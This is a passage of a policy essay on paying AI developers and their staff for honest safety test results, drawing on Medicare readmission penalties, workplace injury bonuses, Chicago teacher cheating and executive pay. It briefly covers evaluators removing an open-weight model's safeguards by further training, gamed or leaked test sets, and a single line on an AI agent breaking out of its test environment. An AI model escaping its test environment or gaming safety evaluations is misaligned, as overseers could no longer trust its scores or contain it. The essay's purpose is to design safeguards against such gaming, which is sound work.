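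A subsidy is the simplest remedy, but evaluators may raise their prices if the government pays most of the bill, so the government would have to agree on a price in advance. With a fee based on revenue, larger developers would help pay for smaller developers' tests. A developer with $750 million in revenue would pay $3.75 million, enough to cover the rest of the smaller developer's test, and would still gain $3.75 million from entering. The fee needs a cap, since a developer with $20 billion in revenue would otherwise pay $100 million for a $2 million test.

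The figure for a shared evaluator assumes $1.5 million for writing the requests and building the software, and $500,000 for testing each system. Sharing also makes scores easier to compare, because every developer takes the same test. But a hazard the evaluator overlooks will go untested at all ten companies, and a leaked set of requests will inflate all ten scores.

Accepting earlier audits saves the most money for developers that have already paid for one, but it also lets a developer commission several audits and submit the most favorable one. To limit this, the evaluator could accept only audits that the developer registered before they began and that covered the same version of the system.

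### Models that anyone can download

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot suspend abusive users, add a filter or withdraw the model. A standard that requires developers to monitor their users would therefore exclude all open-weight models, even those that could do little harm. Clawing back the reward after any serious misuse would be almost as restrictive, because it would hold developers responsible for changes that strangers made to the model.

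A fairer standard would measure how much help a determined attacker could get from each product as released. An evaluator would test a closed chatbot with its safeguards on, while trying hard to get around them. For an open-weight model, the evaluator would also try to remove the safeguards by training the model further, since any user could do the same. An open-weight model could pass if it lacked the dangerous knowledge, perhaps because its developer had left that material out of the training data.

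Under this standard, an open-weight model would often get worse results than an equally capable closed model, but this would reflect a real difference in danger, not unequal access. Both developers could earn a reward for carrying out and reporting a thorough test, whatever the results.

Open weights let the evaluator keep a copy of the exact model that earned the reward and test it again years later. But a reward based on revenue would offer little to a university or company that gives its models away, so a fixed payment would suit them better.

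### One winner or many?

Rehse and colleagues propose that the European Union offer milestone prizes open to any company, university or other institution, but pay only the first to reach each milestone.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five developers would each have to spend €3 million to compete for a €20 million prize for reaching a milestone first. The leading developer has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects €12 million and enters. The other four have a 10% chance each, so each expects only €2 million and stays out. Even if three of them withdrew and the fourth's chance rose to one in seven, it would expect about €2.9 million, still less than its costs.

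If the EU instead paid €4 million to every developer that reached the milestone by a deadline, each of the five could expect to gain €1 million, provided it was confident of success. The EU would spend the same €20 million but get five safer models instead of one. But a sixth developer might also succeed, so the EU would have to limit the number of rewards or set aside more money.

A single prize makes sense if the EU wants a discovery that others can copy cheaply, since paying five developers to find the same method would waste money. It also gives competitors more reason to expose a winner that gamed the test, because disqualifying the winner might bring them the prize. Rewarding every developer that succeeds fits better when each has to do its own costly work to make its system safe. The EU could also combine the two by paying a large sum to the first developer to reach the milestone and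 smaller sums to others that reach it within a year.

Rehse and colleagues mention that the EU could also restrict entry to institutions based in the EU, or require developers to release their models as open source so that others could use the safety techniques. Restricting entry to EU institutions would exclude most of the leading developers. The open-source rule would probably deter companies that make money by keeping their models private, and it could let attackers strip out the safeguards the prize had paid for. Requiring developers to publish the technique but not the model would avoid both problems with the open-source rule. Rehse and colleagues want the EU to pursue secondary goals only if doing so does not alter the incentives.

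### Medicare's penalties for readmissions

Even when everyone takes part, some participants have a harder task. An AI company whose chatbot serves anonymous members of the public will see more attempts at misuse than one that sells only to law firms. If a reward depends on the number of incidents, the first company may lose it because of its users.

American hospitals have argued about a similar problem since 2012, when Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began to penalise hospitals if too many patients returned within 30 days of leaving. The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program covers six conditions and procedures, including heart failure, pneumonia and hip or knee replacement. The maximum penalty rose from 1% of certain Medicare payments to 3% in 2015, but most penalties are much smaller. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 8.1% of hospitals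 faced a penalty of 1% or more for the 2026 fiscal year, and 21.8% faced none.

Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect given its patients' ages, sexes and recorded illnesses. Until 2018, it penalised a hospital that had more readmissions than expected for any covered condition. The expected number did not account for poverty, although a patient with no help at home may be more likely to return even after excellent treatment.

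McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty* that, under the old rules, Medicare would have penalised 91.6% of the hospitals with the largest share of low-income patients in 2019, and 75.9% of the rest. But this gap may have begun to close by itself. AHA, an association of hospitals, reports a study in which hospitals serving many poor patients had larger average penalties in 2013 but no longer did by 2016.

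#### Comparing hospitals with their peers

Congress ordered a change, and in 2019 Medicare sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of stays in which the patient also qualified for full Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Medicare now compares each hospital with the median of its own group. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* explains that the law required total penalties to stay the same, so lowering penalties for some hospitals raised them for others.

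The change mainly helped hospitals with the most low-income patients. McCarthy and colleagues found that the share of these hospitals facing a penalty fell from 91.6% to 77.6%, while the share among other hospitals fell only from 75.9% to 74.4%. Overall, 217 hospitals escaped a penalty and 89 gained one. *Three-Year Impact Of Stratification In The Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Shashikumar, Waken and colleagues, 2022) found that over three years the average penalty fell by only 0.09 percentage points at hospitals with the most low-income patients, and called this "a modest step toward equity". By the 2026 fiscal year, the average penalty was 0.33% at these hospitals and 0.35% at those with the fewest such patients, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025).

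Sorting hospitals into groups also creates arbitrary boundaries. Aswani and Roberts (2023), in *Social risk adjustment in the hospital readmission reduction program*, found that 8.8% of hospitals changed group between 2019 and 2020. Hospitals that moved to a group with fewer low-income patients had higher average penalties than those that stayed, but changes in penalties did not match changes in readmissions. Even within a group, hospitals' shares of low-income patients differed by as much as 69 percentage points. If a government grouped AI developers by revenue, a company near a boundary could gain by moving some sales to a subsidiary. A gradual scale would reduce this incentive.

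#### How much of the improvement was real?

Recorded readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in 2010. Researchers disagree about how much of the fall came from better care, mainly because Medicare adjusts expected readmissions for patients' recorded illnesses. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients return and Medicare expects 20%, a ratio of 1.0. If the hospital starts recording more of its patients' illnesses, Medicare may expect 22% to return. The ratio then falls to 0.91, although just as many patients come back. The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* describes a study that attributed 63% of the reported reduction to changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses.

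That doesn't necessarily mean hospitals were gaming the measure. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, point to a change in Medicare's electronic claim form, which had room for nine or ten diagnoses until 2011 and 25 after that. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, 70% listed eleven or more. When Ody and colleagues counted only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, the extra decline in readmissions after the law passed shrank by 48%, from 1.04 to 0.54 percentage points a year.

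Deliberate manipulation would also have been difficult. When Medicare judges a hospital stay, it ignores many diagnoses recorded only during that stay, so the hospital would have had to record more illnesses during the patient's earlier care.

Ody and colleagues then compared the penalised conditions and hospitals with others the programme did not cover. After allowing for different starting rates, they found that readmissions had fallen about as much in both groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or led to an improvement across the whole health system, about half as large as earlier studies had estimated. But a study by Gupta still found larger reductions where the programme put more pressure on hospitals, according to a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine reproduced in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Does It Do Any Good* (2019).

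MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, maintains that the programme worked. Without adjustment for illness, the share of patients who returned unexpectedly fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016, and better record-keeping cannot explain that fall. MedPAC also argues that hospital patients really became sicker, because doctors treated more milder cases elsewhere. Pneumonia admissions per person fell by 21.9% between 2010 and 2017. MedPAC accepts that part of the adjusted improvement came from coding and that the exact share is hard to determine.

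If an AI regulator adjusted incident rates for risky users, developers would have a similar reason to record more of their users as risky. Publishing the unadjusted rate too would make this easier to notice.

### Does fairness require a lower standard?

CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, long resisted adjusting for poverty. In a draft rule on home health care that Young quotes, officials wrote that they "do not want to mask potential disparities" or weaken incentives to improve care for disadvantaged patients. If Medicare expected worse results from hospitals in poor areas, it might come to accept worse care there.

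Comparing hospitals within peer groups does allow this. Suppose a hospital with many low-income patients has a ratio of 1.04 in a group whose median is 1.05, while a hospital in a richer area has 0.99 in a group whose median is 0.97. Medicare penalises only the second hospital, although its ratio is better. Supporters reply that hospitals with poorer patients still have to compete with one another. In a RevCycleIntelligence article on a related Medicare programme, researchers argue that such grouping "would not let any hospitals off the hook".

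MedPAC (2018) proposed that Medicare score every hospital against the same fixed thresholds and use peer groups only to decide the payment. MedPAC (2019) describes a version with ten groups, each with its own pool of money, divided according to performance. Patients could then see that a hospital had a low score even if Medicare paid it more than a richer hospital with the same score.

The argument for adjustment is weaker for a test of an AI system. Hospitals treat different patients, but an evaluator can send every chatbot the same 500 requests, so small developers don't face a harder test. If the government lowered their pass mark from 90% to 84%, it would reward chatbots that answer up to 16% of dangerous requests instead of up to 10%. Such a chatbot might do less total harm because it has fewer users, but a single user could do serious harm with an answer about a biological weapon.

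The government can instead keep the 90% standard and make it easier for developers to show that their systems meet it. It could pay for small developers' tests, give every developer the same practice requests on the same day, and publish clear instructions for using them. Some small developers would still fail because they could not afford the safety work itself. The government could help them with grants or free access to proven safeguards, but pay the reward only once their systems passed.

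## How should staff and executives be rewarded?

A government can pay a developer for an honest result, but the people who run the test respond to their own pay, promotions and deadlines. The developer can therefore still give its staff reasons to game the test.

Suppose a government pays a developer $10 million for a good score on a safeguard test. If an audit finds gaming, the government takes the money back and adds a $20 million fine. Gaming costs the company $1 million and has a 50% chance of detection, so the company loses $6 million on average by gaming the test. But the manager in charge of the release earns a $100,000 bonus on launch day, which she will miss if the chatbot fails the test. The audit comes two years later, when she may work somewhere else. If detection would do $50,000 of damage to her career, she gains $75,000 on average by gaming the test, even though her employer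 loses money.

Company shares can create the same pressure even without a bonus. An engineer who holds $5 million in shares loses $100,000 if a delayed release cuts the company's value by 2%, and a $20,000 bonus for careful testing would not make up for that. Shares also give her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but only while she holds them.

The temptation to game an evaluation is strongest when the team that has to meet the target also runs the test. If a safeguards team has a quarterly goal of a 90% refusal rate, and also chooses the requests, grades the replies and decides which items are faulty, it can reach the goal without making the chatbot any safer. Its managers may know as little as an outside buyer about how it reached the goal.

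### Bonuses for injury-free months

Employers in other industries have long paid workers for low injury counts, which is much like paying an AI team for a quarter without incidents. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) calls these schemes "rate-based". One might pay each worker $100 for a year with no reported injuries. "Behaviour-based" schemes instead reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had rate-based schemes in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones.

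A worker can keep a rate-based bonus by avoiding injuries or by not reporting them. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed warned that workers would hide injuries, especially minor ones, when the reward was large. But of the six American studies of incentive schemes GAO found from 2001 to 2011, only two examined reporting, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' impressions, and one covered only nurses in two states. Three others found lower injury rates after schemes began, but under-reporting would also lower the recorded rate. One of those three looked at rate-based and behaviour-based schemes separately and found a reduction only for the behaviour-based ones.

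Researchers struggle to count unreported injuries because they rarely have access to workers' medical records. A survey of industrial workers by Glenn Pransky and colleagues, *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999), suggests that many injuries can go unreported. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% had lost time or worked under restrictions because of one. Some barriers to reporting came from managers who wanted to reach a goal of zero reported injuries. The survey did not isolate the effect of bonuses, since workers also feared reprisals or thought that pain was a normal part of the job.

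Group bonuses add peer pressure. If everyone on a team of 20 receives $500 for a month with no reported injuries, a worker who reports a sprained wrist loses her own $500 and costs her colleagues another $9,500, and they will probably know who did it. If each worker's bonus depended only on their own injuries, her report would cost the others nothing. After the first report, the group bonus also gives the team no incentive to be careful for the rest of the month, because the money is already lost.

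Even an honestly reported injury count can miss the risk of a major accident. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, though GAO does not claim that the bonuses caused the explosion. An independent panel later found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions, and that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were operating safely. Common injuries such as cuts and falls reveal little about the risk of an explosion. Similarly, a developer that counts a chatbot's harmful replies learns little about whether an AI agent might break out of its test environment.

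GAO's survey also suggests that companies pass pressure from customers on to their workers. Some customers ask manufacturers for their injury rates before signing a contract. Among contract manufacturers that had been asked, 38% had rate-based schemes, compared with 13% of those that had not. The samples were small, and large manufacturers are more likely to have these schemes anyway, so the requests may not explain the whole difference. Still, a government that buys AI systems based on their safety scores should ask how the developer pays the staff who produce those scores.

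### Why hazard reports are different

In 2016, OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, banned employers from retaliating against workers who report injuries. The rule's preamble treated incentive schemes as generally suspect, partly because they could lead workers to pressure one another, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018). Two years later, under a new administration, the agency issued a memo that interpreted the rule more leniently.

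OSHA's memo (2018) always allows employers to reward workers for reporting hazards or near misses. It also allows them to withhold a bonus after a reported injury if they have taken adequate precautions to ensure that workers feel free to report. A promise not to retaliate may not be enough if reporting means losing a substantial reward. OSHA suggests balancing the bonus with a reward for spotting unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, and a way to check whether workers are willing to report.

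The distinction makes sense because workers who game an injury-free bonus hide information that could prevent the next accident, while those who game a reward for hazard reports only waste a manager's time with trivial ones. Trivial reports are also easier to control, because someone can check each report before rewarding it. The rewards can also be small. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists examples from the guidance for OSHA's recognition programme, such as T-shirts for members of safety committees and modest prizes for suggestions.

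At an AI developer, a bonus for a quarter without safety incidents or failed tests is like a bonus for an injury-free month. An engineer who reports that some of the test requests have leaked into the training data is doing the same thing as a worker who reports a hazard.

GAO found stronger evidence for good management than for any bonus. Of 21 studies of workplace safety culture, 16 linked a good culture to safer behaviour, fewer injuries or more reporting. Many of the studies relied on workers' memories or on samples that may not have been representative, but they suggest that a reward for reporting will achieve little if staff expect their manager to punish them for it.

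### Teachers who changed the answers

Staff can also falsify results outright, and the best evidence on how often they do so comes from Chicago's public schools. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' answer sheets. They had each pupil's answer to every question on a standard test in grades three to seven, from 1993 to 2000, and searched for classrooms with two warning signs:

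- Scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next. Pupils do not keep gains that came from someone else's pencil.
- Answers formed odd patterns. For example, many pupils gave the same block of correct answers, or got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classrooms that had both and subtracted the number they would expect without cheating. As a simplified example, suppose each sign would appear in 5% of 10,000 classrooms without cheating. If the signs are unrelated, about 25 classrooms would show both. If 145 do, cheating probably explains the other 120.

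On this basis, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. To test their method, they altered answers in the data. When they changed six answers for half of a class, the method caught just over half of the crude cases and more than a third of the cleverer ones. When they changed three answers for a quarter of the class, it caught fewer than one in 25.

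In 2002, the school district let them check their suspicions. It retested 117 classrooms under close supervision a few weeks after the ordinary test, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003). The table shows the reading results from the journal version of *Rotten Apples*, in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Gain from 2001 to the ordinary 2002 test | Change on the supervised retest |
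|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classrooms lost more than a full school year's worth of progress, while classrooms that had improved a lot with normal answers kept their gains, so the method could tell good teaching from cheating fairly well. The district investigated 29 cases.

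#### How cheating responded to incentives

In 1996, Chicago raised the stakes by putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and by making pupils in some grades pass the test before they could move up. As one would expect with a pass mark, cheating then rose in classrooms with low-achieving pupils but showed no significant change in those with high-achieving pupils, which were in little danger of missing either standard. In a classroom one standard deviation below average, probation raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%.

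The reforms did not tie teachers' pay to the scores, and during those years the district did not carry out its threat to replace the staff of any elementary school on probation. Even so, the change was large relative to the base rate, so an AI developer should not assume that only big bonuses tempt people to cheat.

Opportunity also mattered. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. This comparison was not an experiment, and according to the working paper only third-grade teachers could test their own classes, so something else about that grade may explain part of the difference. But classrooms that combined two grades, where a cheat would have needed two sets of answers, were 65% less likely to cheat, which also suggests that inconvenience deters cheating.

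An AI developer could have someone outside the safeguards team run the official test. The statistical method used in Chicago would be harder to copy, because it compared thousands of classrooms and a developer has only a few models, but a supervised retest works even for a single model.

### Security and safety in executive pay

Executives decide how a company pays everyone else, so some boards have tried to change what executives are paid for. Microsoft did this after a US government review board concluded in 2024 that avoidable errors at the company had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* describes the Secure Future Initiative, the company's programme to improve its cybersecurity. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that from July, a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's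 annual bonus would depend on their cybersecurity work. The board's compensation committee would judge that work, with advice from an independent assessor.

Security decides a third of the individual-performance part of the bonus, which is a small share of an executive's pay. If that part is half of the bonus, security decides a sixth of the total bonus, and most of a senior leader's pay comes in shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to cut his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million. A committee's judgment is harder to game than a count of repaired faults, but outsiders cannot repeat it to check whether it was fair.

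Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) reports that one company-wide score, calculated by formula, now sets the annual bonuses of its top executives and more than 100,000 other employees. The table shows how the company reached its 2025 score.

| Measure | Weight | Contribution to the 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | 40% | 76% |
| Core earnings per share | 20% | 0% |
| Revenue | 20% | 40% |
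| Safety and execution | 20% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 131% |

Boeing scored below target on safety and execution but paid bonuses 31% above target, because its cash flow and revenue more than made up the difference. Even a zero for safety and execution, which together make up 20% of the score, would have left the score at 116% of target. Safety is only part of that 20%, since "execution" covers matters such as delivering services on time.

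One of the safety measures is the rate of recordable injuries among employees, which was 1.54 against a target of 1.6. GAO's experts worried about bonuses based on such rates, but this one gives each worker little reason not to report an injury, because one report hardly changes the rate for a whole company. The rate is also little evidence of whether Boeing's aircraft are safe. Another safety measure is a set of indicators that Boeing developed with the FAA, the aviation regulator. The FAA had capped production of the 737 MAX after a panel blew out of one in flight in January 2024. It agreed to raise the cap in late 2025, after Boeing had kept these indicators within their limits. The indicators are better evidence because the FAA looked at the results and could have refused to raise the cap.

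Boeing's 2024 share awards depend on cash flow over three years, but Boeing can cut the payout by 25%, or to nothing, if it does not complete two product-safety goals on time, according to *Share-Based Compensation and Other Compensation Arrangements*, part of a company filing. Good financial results cannot make up for missing those goals. But a safety condition like this has no effect if the award would pay nothing anyway. Boeing's 2023 awards to its top executives paid nothing because the company missed its cash-flow target by a wide margin, and the same could happen to the 2024 awards.

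Neither company's results show that linking pay to safety or security made its products safer. Both were under intense pressure from the US government to improve during the same period.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers have published far more about how they test their models than about how they pay the people who run the tests. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must explain how they pay their top executives, but private companies do not have to. Little is public about whether evaluators at the leading developers receive launch bonuses or who decides their promotions. Some developers may link pay to safety without announcing it.

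Many developers promise little independence in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. But a developer without an executive in charge of risk may have no senior manager who can protect an evaluator from a launch team.

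One known pay practice discouraged openness. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. For an employee with millions of dollars in shares, the risk of losing them could have outweighed any bonus for reporting a problem.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers staff incentives in Measures 8.2 and 8.3 of its Safety and Security chapter, which deal with resources for managing risk and "a healthy risk culture". According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), companies that sign must keep risk-management staff "independent and incentivized to correctly estimate risk" and let staff challenge decisions about risk. Under Measure 8.3, they also commit to "not retaliating in any form, including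 any direct or indirect detrimental action" against people who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and negative evaluations.

Paying staff to estimate risk correctly is better than paying them for low risk, but each developer still has to design its own pay scheme. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules behind the code in August 2026. It could learn a lot by asking developers to show what their evaluators' bonuses depend on.

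### Paying the people who run the tests

The simplest way to pay an evaluator is with a salary that does not depend on what the tests find. A developer could add a small bonus for accuracy, like the one for auditors in Gujarat, and have an outside evaluator repeat a tenth of the tests to check it. The bonus should stay small because, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, an evaluator with a lot to gain from matching the standard result has less reason to spend a week investigating a strange one.

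Launch teams should not set evaluators' pay, promotions or deadlines. Evaluators could report to an executive who has no launch target, or to a committee of the board. They still need to talk freely with the engineers who built the model, who often know best how to draw out its dangerous capabilities, but those engineers should have no authority over the result. Shares are a harder problem, because evaluators who own them still lose money from a delay. A developer could pay evaluators more in cash and less in shares, but it might then struggle to compete with rivals offering shares that could multiply in value.

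Boeing offers a partial example of paying for oversight. Its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that the outside director who chairs the Aerospace Safety Committee receives an extra $50,000 a year, twice as much as the chair of the audit committee. The fee doesn't depend on what the committee finds. But outside directors also receive shares, which they collect only after leaving the board, so they still have a stake in the company's value.

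#### Rewards for finding problems

A developer could also pay any staff member who finds a safety problem, once someone outside the team has confirmed it. The amount could range from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $50,000 for one that would have made a release dangerous.

However, a launch bonus could cancel the effect. Suppose a team of 30 will receive $20,000 each if its model launches by June, and an engineer finds a flaw that will take until August to fix. A $50,000 reward for reporting it would leave her $30,000 better off, but her 29 colleagues would lose $580,000 between them. As with a bonus for an injury-free month, they would have a financial reason to want her to stay quiet. The developer should extend the deadline when a confirmed problem causes the delay, or stop paying bonuses for launch dates.

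The reward could also tempt an engineer to plant a flaw and let a friend find it. A rule against paying people for flaws they find in their own team's work would limit this, but the team is often the first to notice its mistakes. A developer could let team members report them without a reward or a penalty, much as the FAA waives fines for pilots who report inadvertent violations.

The scheme should be open to everyone who might notice a problem, and should pay them the same amount for the same finding. That includes security engineers, customer-support staff who hear about misuse, and contractors who write attack prompts or grade replies. If only the safety team could earn the reward, a contractor who recognised test requests in the training data would earn nothing by reporting them and might fear losing the contract. The managers who decide which findings count should not be eligible.

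### Holding back executives' pay

Executives can do more than other staff to shape a result, for example by cutting the time for testing, and the damage may not appear for years, so a developer could hold back part of their pay for several years. Suppose a false score earns an executive a $2 million bonus, and the company holds half of it for three years. If outsiders have a 15% chance of exposing the false score each year, as in the earlier example of delayed rewards, she has a 39% chance of losing $1 million. On average she still gains about $1.6 million. If she would also lose $5 million in shares that she was awarded in other years but has not yet received, her expected loss rises to about $2.3 million, which is more than the bonus.

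The company could take this money from an executive whether or not she knew that the score was false. That would give her a reason to check how her staff produced the score, but also a reason to hide any evidence that it was false until three years had passed. To counter this, the board could let her keep most of the money if she reports a false score before anyone else does, and could have people outside her control investigate suspicions.

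Where pay also depends on financial targets, a safety condition like the one on Boeing's 2024 share awards works better than a weighted score, though executives then have more to gain from an easy condition. The independent board committees called for in the White House accord could set the condition and choose who checks whether it has been met.

### Protecting people who report falsified tests

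Staff who report a falsified test risk retaliation as well as a lost bonus. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, gives some protection. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing risk if they tell the authorities or certain colleagues that they reasonably believe its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation.

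California protects other employees when they report that their employer has broken the law. State law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and restricts false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer promises in its framework to run a particular test of a model's ability to help build biological weapons, an engineer who reveals that her manager faked the result is probably protected. Her protection is less certain if the faked test concerned stalking or fraud, which are not catastrophic risks, and the framework did not mention the test. A developer could fill this gap by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone who reports a faked safety test of any kind.

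A public reward can widen whistleblower protection, because using a faked score to claim government money would usually break other laws. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud on the government can sue on its behalf and generally receives 15% to 30% of what it recovers. If a developer had to repay $30 million for a false safety score, the engineer who exposed it could receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. That would outweigh most launch bonuses, and managers would have reason to worry that any colleague who knew how they had produced the score might report them.
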